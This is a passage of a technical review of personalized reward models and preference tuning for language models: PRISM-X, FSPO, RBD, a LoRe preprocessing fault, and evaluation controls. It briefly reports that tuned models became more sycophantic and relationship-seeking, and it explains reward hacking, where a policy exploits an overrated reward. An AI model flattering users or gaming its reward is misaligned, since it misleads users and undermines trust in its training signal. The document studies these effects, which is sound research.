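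Singh and colleagues found no suitable large set of real preferences, so they built one from simulated users. The main task was answering general questions, such as where to volunteer or what to cook. For this task, they wrote 30 personas for each combination of age, location and gender, 1,500 in all. A language model listed different viewpoints on each question and wrote a response from each, so the responses varied more than with ordinary sampling.

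At first, the personas were too vague to produce consistent choices. One that didn't mention food might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Where the persona didn't determine a choice, the researchers had a model pick a response at random and add a sentence to the persona that would justify it. This lowered the average entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 0.13 corresponds to making the same choice about 97% of the time. The researchers also discarded choices that changed when the order of the responses was swapped, and regenerated the data if users disagreed too much. These steps give the model being trained a clear pattern to learn, but they also remove much of the noise found in real people's choices.

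GPT-4o, which had also scored the training comparisons, judged the results with the persona in view. These are the win rates against the untuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model for simulated users:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past comparisons in the prompt, no tuning | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled tuning with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Untuned model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

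Much of FSPO's lead over the untuned model comes from preference tuning in general, since pooled tuning alone beat the untuned model 72.4% of the time. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, FSPO with eight comparisons per user would beat the pooled model about 64% of the time. With four comparisons per user, FSPO beat the untuned model 72.1% of the time, about the same as pooled tuning.

Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 real people, who each judged nine pairs of responses and then compared personalized responses with a baseline's on 11 other questions. The researchers matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints. People preferred FSPO to the untuned model 68.2% of the time, and to a model with supervised training on the same data 72.3% of the time. Neither baseline had learned from comparisons pooled across users. With simulated users, pooled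 tuning beat the same untuned model by a wider margin than FSPO did with real people, so tuning without personalization could account for the entire human result.

The study also reports 82.8% accuracy in predicting held-out users' choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. Most methods score only 58% to 68% on PRISM. Singh and colleagues don't describe how they separated the comparisons in the model's context from the ones they tested. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, so if the context showed that someone preferred A to B and B to C, the model could infer that they preferred A to C without learning anything about their taste. A gain this large needs to be checked with a test that splits the data by conversation.

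### PRISM-X: four models and 530 returning participants

PRISM-X has the comparison that the FSPO study lacks. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back in September 2025, about two years after they had given their preferences, and 530 people born in 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no further tuning.
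- The prompted model had information about the participant in its system prompt. A random half of participants got demographics only, and the rest also got their own stated wishes and a summary of their past choices by GPT-4o. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, also at random.
- The pooled model was the generic one after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The individual model was the generic one after P-DPO on the same preferences, with the participant's own embedding.

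Both tuned models used rank-8 adapters, β = 0.5 and a single pass over the data. The individual model also used α = 0.5 and ten soft tokens per user, mixed from a bank of ten. All four models were instructed to keep their answers to about 50 words.

Participants completed four trials: one on any subject, one on something that reflected their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each trial they wrote one prompt, saw the four models' responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The experiment produced 8,473 conversations.

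| Measure | Generic | Prompted | Pooled | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening response | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rating, relative to generic | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | $0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic model and the prompted one on every measure in the table. The individual model's lead over the pooled one was much smaller. In the statistical model of the opening choices, the individual model had a 52.8% chance of being chosen over the pooled one (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). Its lead in the rankings was not significant (p = 0.31). In the ratings, it led by 1.46 points (corrected p = 0.035). For comparison, one person's ratings typically vary by about 22 points from conversation to conversation.

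Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how technical errors are handled. In 6.7% of conversations, an error message replaced at least one response, and this happened more often with the pooled model than with the others. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected conversations, the gap between the two tuned models fell to 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they removed whole trials and to 0.4 when they removed every participant who had seen an error. The lead in the opening choices was at least as large under all three exclusions, so it is better evidence that the individual embeddings had an effect.

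The prompted model did worse than the generic one mostly because its answers were shorter. After adjustment for length, it did no worse in the opening choices and rankings. The average rating was 52 for prompts with demographics only, 59 for prompts with the summary, and 65 for the individual model. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and did not optimize the prompts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well prompting works in the strongest current systems.

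### What tuning amplified

Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that PRISM participants preferred longer responses. An extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The tuned models learned to write longer responses, with opening ones averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting itself as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were slightly less opinionated. At equal length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

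Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of why participants rated the tuned models an average of 6.9 points above the other two. Specificity would account for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, and people may have talked longer with models they already liked. But if the estimates are roughly right, most of the advantage came from qualities that participants in general reward. Some of those qualities may not be good for them. Kirk and colleagues cite other experiments that link sycophantic models to dependence, but their own study lasted under an hour and couldn't measure such effects.

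Adjusting for length also narrows the gap between the two tuned models in rankings and ratings. At equal length, they had the same odds of ranking first, and their ratings differed by 0.7 points. The individual model kept its full lead only in the opening choices. Kirk and colleagues take the individual model's remaining advantage over the generic model as a sign that the embeddings capture more than a liking for long answers, but the pooled model also kept an advantage in rankings and ratings.

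### How well simulated participants matched

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, using their demographics, stated wishes and description of their values. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs in the same order |
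|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 78% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

The figures in the second column are converted from the reported Kendall's tau, ignoring ties. The simulations did far better when averaged over everyone, and their strength estimates for the four models correlated with the human results at 0.98 or above. A high correlation is easy to reach with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. The simulation given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, so the simulations gave conflicting results on whether the individual embeddings helped.

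GPT-4o also had its own biases. After its conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the model listed last in 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. It tended to choose stock debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion or recent news. Its messages resembled one another much more than different people's messages did, which is a serious flaw in a test of how users differ. It was also more sycophantic than the participants. In conversations with people, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model's next reply became less flattering.

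### Why the individual part added so little

The most obvious explanation is a shortage of data. Each embedding had ten weights, typically estimated from 19 comparisons. Training also passed over the data only once, so the embeddings may have barely differed between people. If a shortage of data is the cause, the individual model's lead should be larger for people who gave more ratings. The PRISM-X data could show this only if the effect were strong. The lead in ratings has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference in lead between the half of participants with more data and the half with less would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. That difference would have to be nearly 3 points to be distinguishable from noise.

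Another possibility is that the preferences had gone out of date. When participants saw the wishes they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented them, though just under half made changes, mostly small ones. That counts against a large shift, but people may tend to endorse their own words. A wish for honest, unbiased answers can also stay the same while tastes in style change. Participants had certainly gained experience, with daily use of language models rising from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Each participant ranked four models in four trials, which gives up to 24 new comparisons per person. Researchers could test for a shift by fitting one set of embeddings to three of a person's new trials and another to the same number of old comparisons, then seeing which better predicts the fourth trial.

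Kirk and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the pooled model was already partly personal because people who return to the same subjects reveal some of their tastes in their prompts. If so, the pooled model's disadvantage should grow on an unfamiliar subject. The differences between the models did not change significantly on emotional wellbeing, which was a new subject. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because a quarter of the trials is too few to detect a change of a point or two.

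It may also be that people mostly want the same things from a 50-word answer. The experiment can't distinguish this from embeddings that failed to learn, since either would give the individual model a small lead in every group and on every subject.

Participants used the individual model only with their own embedding, never with the generic one or someone else's. Testing those alternatives would have helped with most of these questions. The two tuned models differ in their loss and in the ten extra tokens, so even the small lead might not come from information about the individual. If another person's embedding worked just as well as the participant's own, the embeddings would contain nothing useful about the individual. If it worked clearly worse, the embeddings would have captured real differences between people, and more data might widen the gap.

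### Compared with a separate reward model

Tuning the policy directly takes less computation to set up, because DPO trains one network on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF first trains a reward model and then has the policy generate new responses throughout training. A P-DPO policy also takes little extra computation to run, because the personal part adds only ten soft tokens to each request. The prompts in PRISM-X needed 175 tokens for demographics and 581 with the summary. FSPO takes the most computation to run, because eight comparisons between responses of 250 words take up about 4,000 words of context, unless the service stores a short description of the user and reuses that.

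A reward model is easier to reuse because it can score responses from any language model. It remains useful when the developer replaces the policy, whereas a P-DPO policy and its embeddings have to be trained again. A tuned policy can also score responses through its log-ratio, but it has to run again for every user, which LoRe avoids. However, a developer with a separate reward model still has to get personalized responses from a policy, for instance by using the scores to guide generation.

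Adding a user is easiest with FSPO, which needs only the new user's comparisons in its prompt. With LoRe, the developer must fit a few weights. P-DPO gives a new user the generic embedding. In principle, a developer could freeze everything else and fit only the user's ten weights on the shared bank, but each step would require a forward and backward pass through the whole language model.

All of these methods need the person to compare or rate some responses first. PRISM-X participants gave personalization from ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that use demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions.

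## Testing a per-user model against a population model

A developer testing on recorded choices can easily add the comparison missing from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment by scoring the same held-out pairs again with another user's parameters.

### Five scores for the same pairs

The developer scores every held-out pair with five models:

1. the reward model before any training on these data
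2. a population model tuned on the same comparisons
3. the per-user model with each person's own parameters
4. the per-user model without its individual part
5. the per-user model with another person's parameters

The population model should start from the same language model as the per-user model and get as much tuning. Otherwise the per-user model may score higher only because its shared part is better.

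Removing the individual part of a per-user model means giving everyone the average weights for basis rewards, or the generic user's vector for soft tokens. A separately tuned population model is still needed, because a network that always had a personal vector during training may score badly without one.

Suppose the population model scores 62% and the per-user model scores 65%. If the per-user model still scores 65% without its user-specific parameters, the whole gain comes from a better shared part. If it scores 62% without them and 60% when each user is given another user's parameters, the gain comes from the user-specific parameters. If it scores 66% without them and 62% with another user's, the parameters contain information about each user, but noise outweighs it, and stronger pooling might help.

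A per-user model can also outperform a population model because its user-specific parameters reflect what the person asks about. Testing on prompts that many people judged, or on subjects missing from the person's training data, helps rule this out.

### Splits and controls

A PRISM participant who rates four responses to one prompt supplies six comparisons. If the developer splits these at random, the same texts appear in both training and test data, and a model can infer some test choices from the training ones, as may have happened with FSPO. In PRISM, the conversation continues with the model whose response the person rated highest, so a later prompt can reveal which earlier response that was. The safest split therefore puts each conversation entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. When several people judge the same test prompt, the developer should keep it out of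 the training data for all of them.

A test on unseen users requires leaving those people out of training altogether. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which presents a method for correcting differences in how people use a rating scale, reports that a population model had 64.0% pair accuracy on 278 people left out of its training and 68.3% on nearly all PRISM participants, most of whom were in its training data. Much of this 4-point difference probably comes from familiar data, and the difference is larger than most reported gains from personalization on PRISM.

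Repeated splits also need care, because the same people can end up left out together every time. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses 25 splits that leave out whole users, and balances them to avoid this.

One way to check the procedure itself is to plant a preference. The developer keeps the real responses and the real number of comparisons per person, but replaces the choices with ones that follow a known taste. If the method can't find this taste, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that none exist. Planting weaker and weaker tastes shows how strong a preference has to be before the method detects it.

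The second control uses random labels. The developer decides by coin toss which response in each pair counts as chosen, then reruns the pipeline, including the preprocessing. Held-out accuracy should fall to 50%. If it doesn't, the model can predict the labels from something other than preference.

### How large the noise is

If a model predicts 63% of a person's choices and the test has 15 pairs, the standard error for that person is:

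√(0.63 × 0.37 / 15) = 0.12

The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 87%, so only differences pooled over many people are precise enough to show a benefit.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing accuracies from different tests, because only the pairs on which the models disagree matter. But pairs from one person are not independent. If a model misreads someone's taste, it will probably get several of that person's pairs wrong. With m pairs per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of:

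1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 15 pairs and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, so the standard error is 1.55 times as large. The standard errors in the table are in percentage points and are calculated for two models that disagree on 10% of pairs.

| People | Test pairs | Accuracy of one model, independent pairs | Difference between models, independent pairs | Difference between models, correlated pairs |
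|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Even with 1,000 people, a gain has to reach about 0.8 points to be twice its standard error.

A developer can compute the interval without knowing the correlation by using a bootstrap clustered by user. Each draw samples people at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's pairs, and recomputes the difference between the models. The middle 95% of several thousand such differences gives the interval. Raj used 4,000 draws to test an improvement in predicted ratings.

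The bootstrap doesn't capture the randomness of training, so the developer should also train each model several times. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing the random starting point changed validation accuracy by about 3 points, while moving between neighbouring penalty settings changed it by about 0.1 points. They therefore used the same starting point for every setting, so that they wouldn't select a setting because of its starting point.

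### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the same data. One was an existing reward model with no further training, and another gave a language model the three most relevant of the user's past comparisons in its prompt. These are the accuracies with the largest training sets, of 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons:

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
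| Existing reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Population model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User identifier | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Learned user vectors | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Learned vectors, which share a model across users, beat separate models by 2 points on PersonalLLM and by 6 on P-SOUPS and TL;DR. With only 1,000 comparisons, separate models were well ahead on P-SOUPS, and the two methods were within a point on the other two datasets. VPL and GPO also share information between users, but both did much worse than separate models on the two simulated datasets.

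On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, no method except learned vectors beat the population model, an existing reward model. That was a weak baseline because it had not been trained on the labelers' choices. Five labelers are also too few to usefully estimate how much the gain varies between people.

Average accuracy hides large differences between users. In the per-user results for PersonalLLM, learned vectors scored 57% for the user who most often disagrees with the majority, compared with 71% for that user's separate model and 35% for the population model. GPO did best for this user, at 81%, but scored below 50% for two others.

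Dong and colleagues also adapted models to new PersonalLLM users:

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Separate model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Population model fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With only 100 comparisons from a new simulated user who never chose carelessly, GPO matched a separate model trained on that user's full dataset. When Cai and colleagues tested GPO on real people, it beat the population model by at most 0.4 points. Fine-tuning the whole population model on a new user's comparisons made it worse, even with 300 of them.

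To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the existing reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better response in general tasks:

| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Existing reward model | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| PersonalLLM | Population | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
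| PersonalLLM | Separate for each user | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| TL;DR | Population | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| TL;DR | Separate for each user | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| P-SOUPS | Population | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate for each user | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax", but the population model lost more than the separate models on every measure and every dataset. The losses therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on narrow or contradictory preferences, and personalization reduced them. Without the population model for comparison, personalization would appear to have increased them.

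Most of the methods used Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023. Newer models have better features, which would probably raise the population model's accuracy too. The result for putting past comparisons in the prompt is the most likely to be out of date, because Dong and colleagues attribute that method's near-chance accuracy to the model's limited ability to learn from examples.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

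Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) makes it easy to remove the individual part of a per-user model. Like LoRe, it builds basis rewards from the features of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, but Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a population mean and a personal deviation, as in partial pooling. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a population model with one set of final weights, the shared direction. RBD penalizes the shared and personal parts separately, so the amount of pooling can change without changing the number of basis rewards.

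In the main test, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and held out whole conversation turns. The existing reward model scored 64.0%, and RBD scored about 67%. The individual terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points across training runs and numbers of basis rewards. The whole gain came from the shared direction.

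Neither an overly strong penalty on the deviations nor too little data per person seems to explain this result. Removing the penalty left the contribution at −0.12 points, with a spread of 0.24, and there was no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

Eldagla and colleagues then fitted the shared part to 140 people and adapted it to the other 60. The existing reward model scored 63.8% on these new users.

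| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction | Adapted to the user | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the shared direction. Tuning the penalty separately for each number of comparisons might have kept it from doing worse, since a strong enough penalty leaves every user with the shared direction.

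The same method did find preferences when Eldagla and colleagues built them into 60 simulated users. All the users judged the same pool of responses, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the pairs. On one split, a single direction for everyone scored 52%, a user's own direction 91%, and another user's direction 58%. Over four runs, a user's own direction scored an average of 40 points higher than another user's. On PRISM and the real Community Alignment choices, this difference was about zero.

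They also simulated users with a planted preference among PRISM's own responses, using 15 comparisons per user. Half of the users liked responses further along a chosen direction, and the other half disliked them. Accuracy was 83% with the planted preference and 54% without it.

The planted signal was very strong, however. Along the chosen direction, it was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only 1/64 of its length would lie in any one direction, so the planted signal was about 32 times that size. The only other strength tested was eight times as strong. The control therefore shows that RBD can find a strong division into two opposed groups from 15 comparisons per person, but not that it would find weak or varied tastes.

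RBD also assumes that rewards are linear in the features of a single frozen model, and those features may not capture what people disagree about. Features trained with user labels might capture it, as they did for Barreto and colleagues' simulated users, so the null result may apply only to frozen features. Even when preferences were planted in simulated users, RBD matched only about half of those users to their own direction.

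### The fault in LoRe's preprocessing

Bose and colleagues reported a much larger gain on PRISM. They split 1,286 people evenly into seen and unseen groups. Cai and colleagues later tested the same methods with almost the same design.

| Method | Published, seen | Published, unseen | Rerun, seen | Rerun, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Population model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.2% |
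| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

LoRe beat the population model by 10 points on unseen users in the published results but trailed it by about one point in the rerun. PAL's accuracy also no longer fell sharply from seen to unseen users in the rerun, so the published drop is doubtful evidence that per-user models overfit to the people they train on.

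Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released preprocessing code that could explain an inflated result. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, so converting both to text for the reward model added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected response. A model could then pick the chosen response from its punctuation alone, for any user and prompt. With this fault, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. When both responses were formatted the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

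Testing with random labels would have exposed the fault, because the brackets would have followed whichever response was marked as rejected. An accuracy of 98% is also far higher than the consistency of real people's choices could plausibly allow.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake in the code, this one in LoRe's optional penalty for keeping its basis rewards close to the existing reward model. The code had loaded a column from an unrelated internal matrix as the reference. They switched the penalty off in their LoRe runs, so the mistake doesn't explain LoRe's low accuracy there.

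LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the preprocessing fault had affected the published accuracies. But the fault gave 98% accuracy in the replication, and it is still unclear why the published figure was 71.0%. If all the methods had trained on the faulty texts, the population model should have benefited just as much, yet it scored only 61% to 64%. The published table may have come from a different version of the code than the one released.

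Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their first set of PRISM features because of the fault, but they don't say whether it also affected TL;DR or PersonalLLM. In Cai and colleagues' rerun on TL;DR, LoRe still beat the population model, but by less than one point. Bose and colleagues claimed superior generalization to unseen users when they presented LoRe at a 2025 ICML workshop, and they do not appear to have published corrected figures.

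Later studies that reran LoRe don't depend on the published 71.0%. Lee and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found LoRe slightly less accurate than their population models on unseen PRISM users, so formatting does not seem to have revealed the answer in their tests. Any study that copied the published figure, or used the released preprocessing without checking it, would need correcting.

### Reconciling the null result with reported gains

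Other studies report smaller gains on PRISM, such as the 0.7 points for MRM and 1.4 for VRF on unseen users. These gains don't necessarily contradict RBD. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, a gain of 0.7 points could go undetected even with 1,000 people. A method can also beat a population model even if its per-user part adds nothing. In RBD, the shared direction alone gained about 3 points over the existing reward model, so comparing only against that model would have made personalization look successful.

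The test data also differ. *SynthesizeMe* kept 723 of the 1,500 PRISM participants, chosen partly because their data seemed suitable for personalization, and removed pairs whose ratings were close. RBD used 1,029 participants with no minimum number of comparisons. P-GenRM's gains of 2 to 3 points come from the filtered benchmark, where individual differences may be easier to find. P-GenRM and PLUS also use a trained language model to process text about the user, so they could capture preferences that linear weights on frozen features miss.

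Sometimes the measure explains the difference. Raj fitted each person's ratings as a straight line:

rating = α_u × score + β_u

α_u describes how widely a person spreads their ratings, and β_u describes how generous they are. With partial pooling of both numbers, the typical error in predicting ratings on PRISM fell by 8.6% (95% interval, clustered by user: 7.6% to 9.4%), from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, because knowing how generous someone is helps predict their ratings whatever they are reading.

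Pair accuracy was 68.34% both with and without the personal lines. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, and only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope. People can therefore differ substantially in how they rate responses even when a per-user model is no better than a population model at predicting which response they prefer.

One shared test could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would run RBD, MRM, VRF, PLUS and P-GenRM on the same PRISM participants, split the data by conversation, and compare each method with its own matched population model. They would then test each method with its per-user part removed and with another user's information, using confidence intervals clustered by person. If MRM kept its 0.7-point lead without its inner step, the lead would come from better starting weights. If MRM lost its lead but PLUS and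 P-GenRM still did better with the right person's text than with someone else's, frozen features would probably explain RBD's null result. If no method did better with the right person's information, collecting more comparisons from each participant would be more useful than building another model.

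## From predicting choices to producing better responses

Held-out pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts choices between existing responses. Users benefit only if the model's scores lead to better new responses, and higher accuracy doesn't always have that effect.

### Three ways to use a reward

The simplest use of a per-user reward is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that scores highest on their own reward. The reward is applied to complete responses, as in training, but it has to be accurate on the best few. Suppose each score is the response's true value to the user plus a random error with the same variance. Such a reward ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The best of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, but the highest-scoring response is only 1.25 better, which is half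 the advantage its score suggests.

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward while the policy is still writing. At each step, it takes the most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of:

log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r(x, text so far + v, u)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and λ is 1, the second is chosen only if its reward is more than 0.69 higher. Because the reward model is applied at each token, it has to score unfinished text, although people compared finished responses. The first ten words of an answer may not show whether it will be as short as the user likes.

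Decoding also depends on the size of the scores. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but the reward would then outweigh the language model's probabilities and could make the text incoherent. Different people's scores don't share a unit, so the same λ can be too strong for one person and too weak for another.

The third use is to train a policy on the reward, and the reward has to stay accurate as the policy's responses change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. If the reward overrates some of these, the policy learns to write them, a failure called reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives length and word choice as typical shortcuts. Training a separate policy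 for every user would be too expensive for most services, so a developer would more likely train one policy that takes the user's vector or description as input.

### Reward accuracy and the quality of responses

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested per-user rewards in reward-guided decoding. They set best-of-n aside because writing many responses takes too long. Their first measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the response the person chose gets the higher total decoding score:

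sum over the response's tokens of [log π(token) + λ · r(token, u)]

These are some of their results for new users on TL;DR, with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Population model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
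| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

Only LoRe improved on the language model alone. Rezk and colleagues call these preferences binary and stylistic. The high accuracies suggest that the preferences were simulated, such as a liking for long or short summaries, rather than drawn from the labelers' own choices.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the two larger ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.31 means that the more accurate of two reward models also has the higher policy accuracy 66% of the time, and a tau of 0.08 means 54%. These estimates are rough because they are based on only eight methods. On PRISM, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29. VPL had the highest policy accuracy there, although its reward-model accuracy was 9.5 points below the population model's.

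Policy accuracy still measures how well a method ranks finished texts, and some of that accuracy comes from the language model. To test what the model writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The model writes a title for an abstract, and the score measures how closely that title matches the author's own. In the comparisons used to train and test the rewards, the rejected response is the title of a paper on a similar topic.

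With language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best method was to put eight of the author's past comparisons in the prompt, chosen for their relevance to the new abstract, without using a reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored about 49 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, roughly 3 points more than the best per-user reward. Per-user rewards improved slightly on the unguided model only at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where they did about as well as a population reward.

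Reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to almost equally good titles. Across methods, neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.02. Judging titles by the reward itself was misleading, since the population reward scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

A weakness in the benchmark may explain part of this. A title has to fit its abstract, so a model can often reject another paper's title without any information about the author. The population model did so 85% of the time. Pairwise accuracy on Pref-LaMP is therefore a poor measure of whether a reward has captured an author's style. The language model can also learn from an author's past titles what titles in the field look like. The main comparison has no version with other researchers' titles in the prompt, so some of the 3-point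 lead may have nothing to do with the individual.

The relationship is weak for ordinary reward models too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Ma and colleagues used six existing reward models, none of which received information about the user, to pick the best of 16 responses and to train policies with PPO. The models' accuracy on their benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the quality of the picked responses and 0.37 with that of the trained policies. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations is significant, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor.

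### PReF's human volunteers

In a test of PReF, 28 volunteers judged newly written responses and preferred the personalized ones to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. The volunteers all worked in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Their first 15 choices set their user weights and the other 15 tested the result, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not tell them this. The basis rewards came from simulated users.

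Each test pair contained GPT-4o's ordinary answer, limited to a short paragraph, and a revision of that answer chosen by best-of-n sampling. GPT-4o wrote many revisions, each following a random pair of traits, such as formal and humorous, so that the candidates would vary. The revision that scored highest under the volunteer's reward went into the pair.

The result shows that people preferred the selected revisions to the unrevised answer, but it doesn't show that the selection had to be personal. The traits included rude, unengaging and uncertain, which most people would probably dislike, so a population reward could also have found good revisions in the pool. The study didn't test selection with a population reward or with another volunteer's weights, which would have been an even more direct test of whether personalization mattered.

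Some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of traits may not have covered what the second group cared about. The first group may also have liked revised answers regardless of whose weights were used to select them.

### When training exploits what everyone likes

A reward can rank items well for each person and still train a policy that gives most people the same thing. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this in product recommendation. The policy was a language model that read a customer's purchase history and generated the code of a product to recommend. It was trained by reinforcement learning on the scores that a frozen collaborative-filtering model gave its recommendations.

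They split the score of item i for user u into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score across users, and ε(u, i) is the difference between this user's score and that average. Suppose item A scores 2 for one user and 4 for another, and item B scores 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Recommending B to the first user and A to the second gives an average score of 3.5, but a policy that ignores the user can still average 3 by recommending A to everyone. This is probably also easier to learn, because recommending an item with a high average increases the reward for many users at once, while the policy benefits from ε(u, i) only if it links each user's history to the right item.

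The correction subtracts each item's average score. A then scores −1 and 1, and B scores 1 and −1. Recommending the same item to everyone now averages 0, and the policy can do better only by using the purchase history. A second version also divides by how much the item's score varies across users, so that the items with the most variation don't dominate.

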